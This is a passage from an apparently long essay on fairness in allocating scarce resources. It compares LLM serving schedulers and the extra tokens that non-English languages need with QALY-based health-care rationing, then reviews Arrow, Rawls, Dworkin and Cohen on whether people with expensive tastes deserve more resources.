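An operator with records of past attempts can do better than round-robin. Bae used a related model's success rates on the same problems as a prior, or starting estimate. The system then used Thompson sampling, which makes a random guess at each problem's chance of success, based on the evidence so far, and tries the problem with the highest guess. On competition maths with Pythia-1.4B, the hardest set, this raised the share of problems solved from 14 to 27 per cent. Without such records, no policy Bae tested beat round-robin by more than 0.3 points.

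The gain shrank as Bae added noise to the records. It disappeared when the rank correlation between estimated and true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the problems and the policy. Using stronger models to estimate difficulty from a problem's text added at most 1.7 points on the hardest sets. The gain also depends on the checking program rarely accepting wrong answers. At a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent, the gain almost disappeared.

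Imperfect records made results worse on easier problems. In a test with newer models, round-robin solved 91 per cent of the problems. Relying fully on the records reduced the share solved by 4.2 points with Thompson sampling and by 10.9 points with another standard policy, because the system withheld attempts from the few hard problems that were still unsolved. Giving the records less weight removed the loss. An operator who sorts requests by difficulty can therefore solve more of them in total and still fail some that an operator who knew nothing about their difficulty would have solved.

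Bae's evidence comes from small and mid-sized models, most of them several generations old, working on maths, code and formal proof problems whose answers a program can check. Bae makes no claim about new requests from users or about the strongest current models. The size of these gains may depend on the model, although the formula doesn't.

### Short jobs first

Operators also have to decide which request to serve next. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and longer answers occupy the machine for longer. In an example from *FREESH* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2025), requests of 10, 2 and 1 tokens arrive one second apart at a machine that produces one token per second. If the machine serves them in order of arrival, the long request takes 10 seconds and the other two take 11 seconds each, including waiting, for an average of 10.7 seconds. If it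 always works on the request with the least left to do, the short ones take 2 seconds each and the long one takes 13, and the average falls to 5.7 seconds.

Serving short jobs first reduces the average waiting time because each job delays every job behind it by its own length. This applies the sum rule to waiting time, treating a job's length as the amount of resources it uses.

The long request loses only three seconds in this example, but it can lose far more if short requests keep arriving. According to *EWSJF* (2026), long requests never get a turn if short ones arrive faster than the machine can serve them, a problem engineers call starvation. *Justitia* (2025) describes a test with AI agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. The experimenters submitted one large job and then a small one every second. When the machine gave priority to the job with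 the least work left, the large job's delay kept growing with the number of small ones, whereas under a fair scheduler the delay had a limit.

Other measurements vary with how busy the machine is. In speech recognition, *Duration Aware Scheduling for ASR Serving Under Workload Drift* (2026) reports that serving short recordings first at moderate load cut the median delay by 23 per cent and raised the 90th-percentile delay by 5 per cent. At the highest load, the median fell by up to 73 per cent, but the few long recordings kept being passed over. *Clairvoyant* (2026) reports that long requests waited more than 300 seconds when nothing limited how often short ones could overtake them. With a limit, the median time for short requests was still 35 per cent lower than when requests were served in order of arrival, and 18 per cent of the long requests waited past the limit. The 18 per cent figure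 comes from a test with only 30 requests of all lengths, so it may reflect just two or three cases.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested two rules that favour short requests and found no starvation, meaning that no long request was left waiting indefinitely, even with the machines at 99 per cent of capacity. Long requests, which made up one in ten, took about 88 seconds on average, the same as under a common scheduler that does not rank requests by length. Those that arrived late did no worse than those that arrived early. The slowest request took about 250 seconds, compared with 206 under the common scheduler.

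The mix of requests probably explains why this result differs from the others. The long requests in this test had about 8,000 tokens each and the short ones about 225, so the short ones made up only a fifth of all tokens and could not keep the machines busy by themselves. Long requests risk starvation mainly when short requests alone come close to using all the machines' capacity. A person with long requests is therefore most at risk on a busy service where nearly everyone else sends short ones.

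Operators can reduce the danger by counting waiting time in a request's favour. In *Chimera* (2026), a request temporarily moves ahead once the scheduler has passed over it a set number of times in a row. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) reports that a safeguard against starvation raised the average delay slightly and cut the 90th percentile substantially. Li and colleagues give newer and shorter requests a head start rather than absolute priority, so a long request that has waited long enough still goes first. In one mixed workload, their method cut the 99th percentile of total time by 35 per cent but raised the average by 19 per cent, compared with a rule that was given every request's length and favoured the least remaining work. A planner who raises ρ similarly accepts a worse total to get a better result for the worst off.

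Batching can favor long requests over short ones. Machines usually process requests in batches, and each step's duration depends mostly on the longest request in the batch. A short request that shares a batch with a long one therefore runs more slowly than its length requires. Yao and Zhou (2026), in *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling*, describe this as short jobs subsidizing long ones, and propose batching requests together only if they have made similar progress.

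### Equal tokens for each client

An operator can also try to divide computing capacity equally among clients, whatever they ask for. Many services limit requests per minute, but this treats long and short requests alike. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares a client who sends requests of 2,000 tokens with one whose requests are 200 tokens. Serving equal numbers of requests would give the first client ten times as much capacity.

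Sheng and colleagues' alternative, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total of the tokens processed for each client. Output tokens can count for more than input tokens because they take more work. Whenever there is room, the machine takes the next request from the client with the lowest total. When a client returns after an absence, their total is raised so that they can't build up priority by staying away. Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two clients who both have requests waiting never exceeds a fixed bound.

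This divides resources equally, as the product rule also does under the share formula. The client with long requests gets as many tokens as the other client but only one answer for every ten the other receives. If each answer matters equally, the client with long requests is less satisfied despite having an equal share.

Later researchers criticize the Virtual Token Counter for treating equal tokens as equal service. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, show that a few long requests and many short ones with the same total tokens differ greatly in delay and chip use. Equinox keeps two scores for each client, one for tokens and delay and the other for machine use, and serves the client with the lowest combined score. The first score divides a request's tokens by a number that grows with its waiting and running time, so slow requests count less against the client who sent them. Wei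 and colleagues report up to 60 per cent less waiting for the first token than with the Virtual Token Counter and 13 per cent more fairness, though the fairness figure depends on their choice of measure.

In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) worry more about clients who ask for little. In one of their tests, three light clients each requested 50 tokens per answer and a heavy one requested 6,000. Their system, FairInference, estimates when each token would arrive if every client had a fixed, equal share of the machine, and aims to deliver it no more than a set delay after that time.

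| Scheduler | Light clients' wait for a first token (99th percentile) | Heavy client's output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 217 s | 1,358 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 92.5 s | 1,087 |
| FairInference, 1 s allowance | 1.06 s | 901 |
| FairInference, 5 s allowance | 1.14 s | 1,187 |

With the five-second allowance, the light clients waited about a second, and the heavy client also got more service than under the Virtual Token Counter. The light clients' long waits were therefore not necessary to serve the heavy one. But FairInference's delay guarantee covers only clients who use less than their fair share, so someone whose requests regularly need more has no such guarantee.

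Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, use a measure of fairness that suits long tasks better. They divide the time an agent's task takes on the shared machine by the time it would take alone. If two tasks both take twice as long as they would alone, they score the same, even if one has lost a minute and the other an hour. Because each task is compared with itself, needing a lot of computing doesn't in itself count as taking too much. Lee and colleagues then adjust the ratio for how busy the machine is, based on what equal sharing among the active tasks would have provided. Their scheduler gives priority to agents that have fallen behind. It reduced the 99th percentile of adjusted slowdown by 44 per cent on average, while processing between 92 and 127 per cent as much work as the systems they compared it with.

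### Requests and people

The comparison with costly desires is limited because these systems count requests or clients, not people. Bae's problems come from benchmarks rather than from users, and a scheduler's client may be a company with thousands of users. If everyone sends a mix of easy and hard requests, an operator who favours the easy ones does not disadvantage anyone in particular. Each person waits longer for some answers and less for others, and most may gain overall. This resembles Harsanyi's choice behind the veil, except that everyone actually occupies both positions in turn. A person is disadvantaged only if their requests are regularly the hard ones.

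People who write in certain languages need more computing for nearly everything they ask. The tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces called tokens, learns from mostly English text, so it tends to cut other languages into more pieces. Researchers measure the difference by counting tokens in translations of the same text. *Inherited Weights* (2026), for instance, uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. A ratio of 2 means that the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English, which doubles its price where services charge per token.

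*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured seven tokenizers in current use, six of them on 124 translations of the same news articles. The median translation took between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as the English original, depending on the tokenizer.

| Language | Lowest ratio to English | Highest ratio to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.31 | 1.58 |
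| Hindi | 1.34 | 4.56 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.36 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 14.32 |

If an operator gives everybody the same number of tokens, a Khmer speaker on the least suitable tokenizer can read and write about 7 per cent as much as an English speaker. The amount of text that a model can take into account at once shrinks by the same ratio. Serval calculates that 128,000 tokens of French hold as much content as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English. Prices can widen the gap. One of Google's models costs twice as much per input token once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation of a long task, the French version passed that threshold at the 29th step and the English version at the 41st. Between those steps, each French step cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

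The ratios depend heavily on the tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports a ratio for Marathi of 5.04 on the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1.82 on the later GPT-4o's. *M-GATE* (2026) finds that the choice of tokenizer alone can change the number of tokens a language needs by a factor of four to six. The alphabet explains only part of the ratios. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba had the highest ratio of the languages tested on GPT-4o's tokenizer, although it is written in the Latin script. Serval also trained small tokenizers on different mixes of English and French text, and raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the ratio for French from about 1.8 to 1.17.

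A language's high *c* thus results partly from decisions by the people who build tokenizers, much as the price of film made Paul's photography expensive in Cohen's example. Once the tokenizer is in place, the machine still has to process every extra token. Equal token quotas therefore allow speakers of the language less content, though few of them chose their first language and none chose the tokenizer. An operator could instead allow everyone the same amount of content and convert it into tokens at each language's own rate. Khmer speakers would then get up to 14 times as many tokens as English speakers, and if the machine was already at capacity, everyone's allowance would have to shrink.

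## Cost-effectiveness rationing in health care and its critics

Health services also divide a fixed budget among people whose needs differ greatly in cost, and some publish the rules they follow. The usual rule resembles the sum rule but adds up health instead of satisfaction. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equivalent.

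In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord explain how to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Each state of health has a weight between 0, for a life no better than death, and 1, for full health. Multiplying the weight by the number of years spent in that state gives the QALYs. Blindness commonly has a weight of 0.5, so 20 years of life without sight count for 10 QALYs, the same as 10 years in full health. A treatment's benefit is the difference between the QALYs a patient can expect with it and without it.

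### From a ranking to a threshold

*Affordability and Value in Decision Rules for Cost-Effectiveness* (Bilinski, MacKay and colleagues, 2022) sets out how a planner would get the most health from a fixed budget. For each treatment, she divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs, compared with the care patients would otherwise get. She ranks the treatments from lowest to highest cost per QALY and buys them in that order until the money runs out. The cost per QALY of the last one she buys is her threshold. A new treatment that costs less per QALY than this should be funded in place of the least cost-effective treatment on the list. If it costs more, the money would produce more health if it stayed with the treatments already funded.

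Suppose a planner has £1 million to treat two groups of 100 patients each. Treatment gives every patient one QALY, but it costs £10,000 per patient in the first group and £50,000 in the second.

| Rule | Treated in first group | Treated in second group | Money for first group | Money for second group | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most QALYs | 100 | 0 | £1,000,000 | £0 | 100 |
| Equal money per group | 50 | 10 | £500,000 | £500,000 | 60 |
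| Equal chance per patient | about 17 | about 17 | £167,000 | £833,000 | about 33 |

The last row is based on treating one patient from each group, which costs £60,000 in total. A budget of £1 million covers that between 16 and 17 times.

"Treat both groups equally" could mean either of the last two rows. Equal spending gives each patient £5,000, which is too little for treatment, but each group could pool its money and hold a lottery for the treatments it buys. Patients in the first group would then have a 50 per cent chance of treatment and those in the second a 10 per cent chance. To give everyone the same chance, the planner must spend five times as much on the second group as on the first. If a group's satisfaction is its members' chance of treatment, the sum rule selects the first row, the product rule the second and the worst-off-first rule the third.

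Under the first rule, the second group gets nothing until the budget passes £1 million. After that, each additional £50,000 treats one more person, and it takes £6 million to treat everybody.

Health economists disagree about how to set a real threshold. In Bilinski and colleagues' survey of 170 researchers, 42 per cent wanted to derive it from the existing budget and 41 per cent from what society is willing to pay for health, even if that meant a larger budget. The difference matters most when a treatment is good value but many people need it. The hepatitis C drug Sovaldi cost $84,000 for a 12-week course when it reached the US market. Its cost per QALY was below the usual American threshold of $100,000, yet governments and insurers struggled to pay for it.

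### Patients whose illness happens to be expensive

In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris objected that this method always puts people whose conditions are cheap to treat ahead of those whose conditions are expensive. He cited a BBC calculation of what a health authority could get for £200,000: 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis, 266 from hip replacements or 1,197 from anti-smoking campaigns. A strict ranking would fund the campaigns first and dialysis last, although dialysis patients die without treatment. Dialysis could still be funded, since a campaign soon reaches most of the people it can persuade, but only with money left over from the other programmes.

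"Always" is too strong, as one of Harris's own cases shows. Seven people will die without treatment. Treatment would give six of them one more year each and the seventh, George, seven more years, but George's operation costs five times as much as any of the others. The same money would give the others only five years in total. George therefore has the lowest *c*, the cost of a unit of benefit, and ranks first despite having the most expensive treatment.

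Harris thinks that choosing George is wrong too, because more people would live if the money went to the others. He says that each life counts for one and that a health service should save as many lives as it can. This is in tension with his complaint about expensive conditions, because if the treatments in the worked example were life-saving, counting lives would also mean treating 100 patients from the first group and none from the second. He adds that any choice between patients must show no unjust preference. This seems to favour a lottery, but an equal lottery would save about 33 people instead of 100.

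He responds by rejecting the fixed budget. The state does not deny anyone a fair trial because the trial would be expensive, and he thinks life-saving treatment deserves the same priority, ahead of much of what governments spend on defence. This may be a good argument for a larger health budget, but a larger budget would only move the cut-off, since health services are unlikely to run out of further treatments to buy.

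The economist Alan Williams, whom Harris calls the architect of QALYs, replied in the same journal that a service should provide an improvement in health "unless it prevents a greater improvement being offered to someone else". This is the main reply to most criticisms of cost-effectiveness rationing. In the worked example, treating one patient from the second group leaves five patients in the first group untreated. Those five did not choose their illness either, and each has as much to gain.

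These other patients are hard to identify. Someone who cannot get a new drug can tell a newspaper, but patients who lose care because the money went to that drug rarely learn why. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, acknowledges that it lacks complete information about competing programmes. Being unable to identify the patients who lose care is a poor reason to give them less weight.

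Williams's reply shows that helping the second group leaves less for the first, but not that the second group should get nothing. Each patient in the second group has as strong a claim as any patient in the first, so the planner can refuse that patient only by adding up five people's claims against one. Someone might accept that the number of people helped matters a great deal and still think that every patient should have some chance of treatment, and so prefer something like the middle row of the table.

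### Disability and double jeopardy

A high cost per QALY can also result from a small measured benefit. If a £10,000 treatment extends life by one year, it costs £10,000 per QALY for a patient otherwise in full health and £20,000 for a blind patient whose life has a weight of 0.5. The blind patient's *c* is therefore twice as high, as it is for the disabled person in Sen's example.

Harris argued that ranking patients by QALYs can expose disabled people to double jeopardy. He imagined an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia if treated, and another patient who would get about five years of good health. Both want to live equally. If treating the other patient yields more QALYs, the accident victim first loses the use of his legs and then, because of that loss, loses priority for treatment.

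*Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) replies that it is strange to insist that lives have equal value without asking how much each person stands to gain. On Harris's view, it would be better to postpone the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month than to give a teenager many more decades. This is a strong objection to counting lives alone, but it concerns how long people would live. Someone can agree that the teenager's extra decades matter and still deny that a year in a wheelchair counts for less than a year without one.

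Singer, McKie and colleagues address disability directly in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*. As Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explains, they appeal to a veil of ignorance, as Harsanyi did. If two patients would live equally long but only one would recover fully, someone behind the veil can expect more QALYs by giving that patient the only dose. Harris rejects both the veil and the assumption that some lives are worth more than others, according to *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, a later rejoinder to him. The veil argument also requires the person behind the veil to accept the QALY weights as a measure of how good each life would be for her, which is part of what disabled critics dispute.

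Giving every disability a weight of 1 would protect blind people who need life-saving treatment, but curing blindness would then gain no QALYs. Reformers therefore tend to treat extending life and improving its quality separately. Beckstead and Ord describe a proposal by Erik Nord and others to ignore the quality weights when a treatment saves a life, provided that the patient considers that life worth living. A brief from the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, lists six alternatives to the standard QALY. One of them, the equal value of life years gained, similarly gives an added year the same value whether or not the patient is disabled.

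Beckstead and Ord argue that every such repair creates a new problem. Alice and Beth, both 20, have a fatal disease, and there is only enough medicine for one of them. Option X gives Alice 45 years of life, but she will be blind. Option Y gives Beth 60 years, but she will also be blind. Option Z gives Beth 35 years in full health, and after much thought she strongly prefers Z to Y.

Suppose a planner can give Alice 45 more years of life blind (X), or give Beth either 60 more years blind (Y) or 35 more years sighted (Z). Y seems better than X, because Beth would gain 15 years more than Alice and both would be blind. Z seems better than Y, because Beth prefers it and it makes no difference to Alice. But if blindness must not count against Alice, X seems better than Z, because she would gain ten years more than Beth. These three judgments form a cycle, so any consistent ranking has to reject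 one of them. Maximizing QALYs means rejecting the third, since X, Y and Z are worth 22.5, 30 and 35 QALYs if a year of blindness counts as half a year of sight. Ignoring the quality weights means rejecting the second, since Beth's 60 years would then rank above the 35 she prefers. Beckstead and Ord show that lotteries lead to the same difficulty, because the planner must still decide who gets the better odds.

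The argument works for any condition that people would give up years of life to avoid, which surely includes severe pain. But the argument does not show that blindness is such a condition, or that 0.5 is the right weight for it. If Beth, once blind, would rather have the 60 years, there is no circle. Much of the practical dispute is therefore about who should decide the weights.

### Oregon's ranked list

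Oregon tried to ration health care openly in the early 1990s. Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes, covered many treatments in the state but left out many poor people. The state proposed to cover more people and fewer treatments. According to a local newspaper editorial, *Bush pulls plug; Oregon plan DOA* (1992), the plan would have added 120,000 people to Medicaid and guaranteed coverage for 587 of 709 ranked procedures. To rank the procedures, a state commission combined medical information with a telephone survey about quality of life, then moved some treatments up or down by hand to reflect community values.

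The plan needed federal permission, which the Department of Health and Human Services refused on 3 August 1992. HHS (1992) found considerable evidence that the list reflected an assumption that a disabled person's life was worth less than other people's, which conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The main evidence was the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to rate life with that disability lower than people who have it do, and Oregon's own commission had noticed this pattern in the answers. The survey also affected the list's rankings. When Oregon replaced the survey's values with 0.5 for every condition, more than 120 treatments moved by at least 30 places and one moved by 161.

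HHS also objected to how the list treated liver transplants. Transplants for cirrhosis caused by alcohol were at line 690, too low for coverage, while transplants for other kinds of cirrhosis were at line 366. HHS could see no medical reason for the difference and concluded that Oregon was excluding people because of their alcoholism, which counts as a disability.

HHS named the cost of procedures as a factor Oregon could lawfully consider. It also cited a 1985 Supreme Court decision that let a state cut the hospital days it covered from 20 a year to 14. Such a limit gives everyone the same number of days but does the most harm to people who need more. Disability law thus protected patients whose lives the list undervalued, but not patients whose treatment was simply expensive.

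The Clinton administration approved a revised plan listing 688 treatments in March 1993, as Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993) reported. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* notes that federal officials still had concerns about disability law and asked for further changes. Meanwhile, the people the plan would have added to Medicaid had to wait. The debate has continued, and the National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022) reported that Oregon was still using the QALY.

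### US limits on QALYs in 2026

Federal law now explicitly restricts the use of QALYs. One provision, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, bars Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 similarly bars officials negotiating Medicare drug prices from using evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's.

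A 2024 regulation goes further and covers any programme that receives money from HHS, including state Medicaid programmes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), these programmes may not deny or limit a service by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. Texas and other states challenged the wider set of rules that contains this one, and on 23 September 2026 a federal judge struck out the parts about caring for disabled people in the community. The *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) does not list the value assessment provision among the deletions, and DREDF, a disability rights organisation, confirms that the rest of the rules still stand. According to congress.wiki's summary, a bill introduced in June 2025 would put a broader ban into statute, covering Medicaid and health insurance for federal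 employees as well as Medicare.

All these measures, like HHS's objection to Oregon, are about undervaluing people's lives. A state that ranked life-saving treatments by cost per year of life, with no adjustment for quality, would not discount anyone's life because of disability. A blind patient would get the same priority as a sighted one with the same illness, but the £50,000 group would still come last.

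### Severity and rare diseases in England

Adding up QALYs also doesn't account for how ill people are to begin with. Raising a patient's quality of life from 0.2 to 0.4 for a year counts the same as raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. Treating the sickest first instead has the same problem as the worst-off-first rule in Harsanyi's cases. Bunnik (2023) calls this problem the bottomless pit in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*.

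NICE takes a middle course by giving extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions. From 2009 it did this mainly for treatments at the end of life. OHE, a health economics institute, reports that critics found this too narrow and that British surveys typically found no public support for favouring the dying. NICE now bases the extra weight on how much future health patients lose under existing care, compared with people of the same age and sex.

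| Share of future health lost | QALYs lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 85% | Fewer than 12 | 1 |
| 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 | 1.2 |
| 95% or more | 18 or more | 1.7 |

Whichever column gives the higher weight applies. For example, a young patient who would normally expect 24 QALYs but now expects 5 has lost 79 per cent of her future health, which earns no extra weight, but she has also lost 19 QALYs, which earns a weight of 1.7. An old man who would normally expect 8 QALYs but now expects 0.3 gets the same weight because he has lost 96 per cent.

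These weights are modest compared with those implied by the rules discussed earlier. If a person's satisfaction is their remaining health as a fraction of normal health, the product rule would count a small gain to someone who has lost 95 per cent of normal health 20 times as much as the same gain to a healthy person. For that person, a weight of 1.7 corresponds to an inequality aversion (ρ) of about 0.18, which is much closer to the sum rule than to the product rule. NICE has recommended research on whether its weights match public values.

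In 2026, after a government decision, NICE raised its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The health minister Baroness Merron (2026), answering a parliamentary question in *Prescription Drugs*, said that the increase was part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States, so it had little to do with the arguments above. NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year, and it expects the change to add three to five medicines a year.

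A treatment that costs more than £35,000 per QALY can still be approved, but the higher the cost, the stronger the case must be. In the worked example, the £10,000 treatment passes easily and the £50,000 one normally does not. A severity weight of 1.2 would lower the second treatment's cost to about £41,700 per weighted QALY, which is still above the range, while a weight of 1.7 would lower it to about £29,400, which is within it. If the two groups competed for the same £1 million, though, the second group would need a weight of more than 5 to come first.

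The threshold may already favour people who need expensive new drugs. Bilinski and colleagues cite an estimate that treatments costing more than about £13,000 per QALY are an inefficient use of money in the UK. If other NHS care produces a QALY for that amount, funding a drug at £35,000 per QALY deprives other patients of about 2.7 QALYs for each one it provides. NICE does not follow the sum rule or claim to. It accepts that some treatments it recommends for severe conditions will reduce the population's total health, and says there is a moral reason to give more weight to health gains for people with those conditions.

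NICE makes its largest allowance for very rare diseases, where the threshold is £100,000 per QALY. It rises for treatments with large benefits, up to £300,000 for those that gain a patient at least 30 QALYs. A treatment that gains 30 QALYs could therefore cost £9 million per patient and still be acceptable. At £25,000 per QALY, the same money would buy 360 QALYs elsewhere.

NICE justifies this by the difficulty of developing and testing medicines for very few patients. Rarity raises the price of a medicine much as it can raise the price of an unusual hobby, because few buyers share the fixed costs. This is a reason to pay companies more, but it does not show that people with rare diseases have a stronger claim than anybody else. Someone with a common illness that costs £200,000 per QALY to treat did not choose their illness or its price either, but gets no such allowance. The extra weight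 also depends on how much patients gain, whereas severity weighting depends on how much they have lost. *NICE’s new methods* criticises more generally the way special exceptions to the threshold have become normal.

### From illness to desire

The main reply to critics of cost-effectiveness rationing applies to any scarce resource, including money for claret, but their criticisms are harder to extend from illness to expensive tastes.

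Harris's case depends on the importance of staying alive, because people need to be alive to have almost anything else they want. That is why he compares treatment to a fair trial, a comparison few people would make for claret. The double jeopardy objection applies only to people who have already suffered a misfortune, but, as Cohen pointed out, a person with an expensive taste may be glad to have it. Severity weights give priority to people who have lost most of their future health, whereas a wine drinker without wine may be disappointed but still healthy and comfortable.

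The QALY is also an imperfect measure of preference satisfaction, because it gives a condition the same weight no matter who has it. A pianist and a singer who each lose a finger lose the same number of QALYs, although the pianist probably minds more. This keeps expensive tastes out of the calculation. It also means that the double-jeopardy objection applies more to QALYs than to preference-satisfaction objectives in general. Harris's two patients have equally strong desires to live, so an objective that counted strength of desire would rank them equally if their treatments cost the same. The objection about expensive conditions applies to both QALYs and preference-satisfaction objectives.

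That objection is persuasive largely because most costly illnesses are unchosen needs. Extending it to tastes requires a further argument, for example that people do not choose their tastes either, or at least not what those tastes cost. Dworkin resists this extension, holding that people should bear the cost of their own tastes. He deals with illness and disability separately, by asking what insurance people would have bought against them.

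Choice complicates the ethics of illness too. Bunnik reports that members of the public consistently want to give lower transplant priority to patients who harmed their own health, for instance by drinking. She rejects this partly because addiction is a treatable illness with causes largely outside the patient's control. That argument would not help someone who knowingly took an avoidable risk. She also argues that excluding such patients conflicts with the equal moral worth of persons. This argument would protect the risk-taker as well, and it is hard to see why it should apply only to people who are ill. But equal worth does not settle how much other people should give up to meet anyone's costs, whether they come from an illness or a taste.

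## Equalizing satisfaction and the expensive-tastes objection

Under equality of welfare, other people should give up as much for someone with a costly desire as it takes to leave everybody equally well off. On Dworkin's definition, a division achieves equality of welfare when no further transfer of resources would make people more equal in welfare. If welfare means satisfaction, and satisfaction is *x*/*c* as before, the worst-off-first rule picks the same division. The person with the costly desire now gets the larger share, which leaves less for everyone else.

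### Who pays, and how much

To reach a satisfaction of *s*, each person needs *c* × *s* in resources. These amounts must add up to the budget *B*, so the level that everybody can reach together is

*s* = *B* / (the sum of everyone's *c*)

Suppose 100 people share £10,000 and 99 of them have a *c* of 1. The table shows what happens as the hundredth person's *c* rises.

| His *c* | His satisfaction with an equal share (£100) | His share if all are equally satisfied | Everyone's satisfaction |
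|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | £100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | £388 | 97.1 |
| 100 | 1 | £5,025 | 50.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | £9,902 | 0.99 |

At a *c* of 4, each of the others gives up about £3 and the satisfaction of the person with costly desires almost quadruples, which doesn't seem oppressive. But if half the group had a *c* of 4, everyone's satisfaction would be 40, so the burden depends on both how many people have costly desires and how costly those desires are.

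People with equal wealth can also have unequal welfare because the things they like differ in price. In *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Knight (2009) describes Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Steve likes steak, which costs £10, and gets 10 units of welfare from his money. Harry likes hamburgers, which cost £2, and gets 50. A welfare egalitarian considers this unjust, while someone who wants equal wealth does not. If Steve can buy steak by the slice, equal welfare requires Harry to give him £6.67. Each then has about 16.7 units, which means Harry loses about 33 and Steve gains fewer than seven.

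Dworkin concedes that equality of welfare is immediately appealing. Resources are valuable for what they do for people, so a planner who cares only about equalizing bank balances seems to have mistaken the means for the end. Equality of welfare also explains why a blind child should inherit more than a sighted one. But the same reasoning implies that a playboy should inherit more than a poet, which most people reject.

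### Arrow's challenge and Rawls's answer

The economist Arrow (1973) introduced the claret drinker to this debate in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. He was objecting to Rawls's proposal in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society should compare people by their primary goods, such as liberties and income, rather than by their satisfaction. Arrow imagined one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without plovers' eggs and claret from before phylloxera, the insect that ruined French vineyards in the nineteenth century. If they have the same income, they are equally well off by Rawls's measure.

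Arrow allowed that this might seem facetious, and added the case of a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If equal income doesn't make the haemophiliac equal to others, Rawls has to put health on his list of primary goods. He then needs a rate of exchange between health and wealth, and setting that rate brings back the problem of people's differing satisfactions, which the list was meant to avoid.

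Rawls's 1982 essay answers only half of this, because it sets special medical needs aside. On tastes, he argues that people have some part in forming their own ends, so anyone who wants to give the wine lover more must show that it is unreasonable to hold him responsible for his preferences. That means treating him as a passive carrier of desires. People with modest tastes have presumably fitted their wants to the income they could expect. Rawls thinks it unfair to give them less so that others can escape the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

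The answer depends heavily on the word "presumably", since someone may like beans without having disciplined himself to, and someone who grew up with fine wine may not have lacked foresight. Cohen also finds the answer hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls holds that effort earns no reward in its own right, because it depends partly on natural ability and good fortune and nobody can work out how much. Cohen asks why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, while people who are partly responsible for their tastes must bear the full cost of them.

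Rawls has another reply that avoids this difficulty. He holds that a desire, however intense, is not in itself a reason in matters of justice, just as the strength of a belief does not make it true. This reply requires no view about how people acquired their tastes. But it rejects satisfaction as a measure from the start, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the purpose of resources is to produce satisfaction.

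### Louis

Dworkin had published his own version of the case a year earlier, using nearly the same food and drink. His character Louis needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare and, as Cohen stresses, has deliberately trained himself to need them.

Suppose ten people each have £100, a *c* of 1 and a satisfaction of 100. One of them, Louis, then cultivates his taste until his *c* is 2. To make everyone equally satisfied again, the planner must raise his share to £182 and cut the others to £91 each, which leaves all ten at a satisfaction of 90.9. Louis ends up less satisfied than when he began, so he must have some other motive, and Dworkin supposes that he is trying to make his life better in some way. With only his original £100, his satisfaction would fall to 50. Equality of welfare spares him about four-fifths of that loss by taking money from the other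 nine, who had no say in his choice. In a group of a million, he would bear almost none of the loss.

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the planner should refuse Louis extra resources for his expensive taste. The planner can do this without disapproving of him. Cohen thinks people may have many good reasons to develop an expensive taste, but that nobody else has to pay for it.

A defender of equal welfare could make an exception for expensive tastes. Dworkin considers a version of the ideal that ignores differences in welfare arising from certain sources, such as tastes in drink. The exception needs a reason, or it is only a list of cases in which the theory gives the wrong answer. The obvious reason for refusing Louis extra resources is that he chose his taste.

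### Fair shares

Dworkin thinks this reason is incomplete. According to Cohen, he argues that Louis's choice counts against him only if paying for it would give him more than his fair share of resources, and that we must therefore have some idea of a fair share that does not depend on welfare. If so, people who refuse Louis already believe in something other than equality of welfare. Dworkin says it would take great ingenuity to explain the refusal without the idea of fair shares. His own account of fair shares is equality of resources, which he works out through an imaginary auction.

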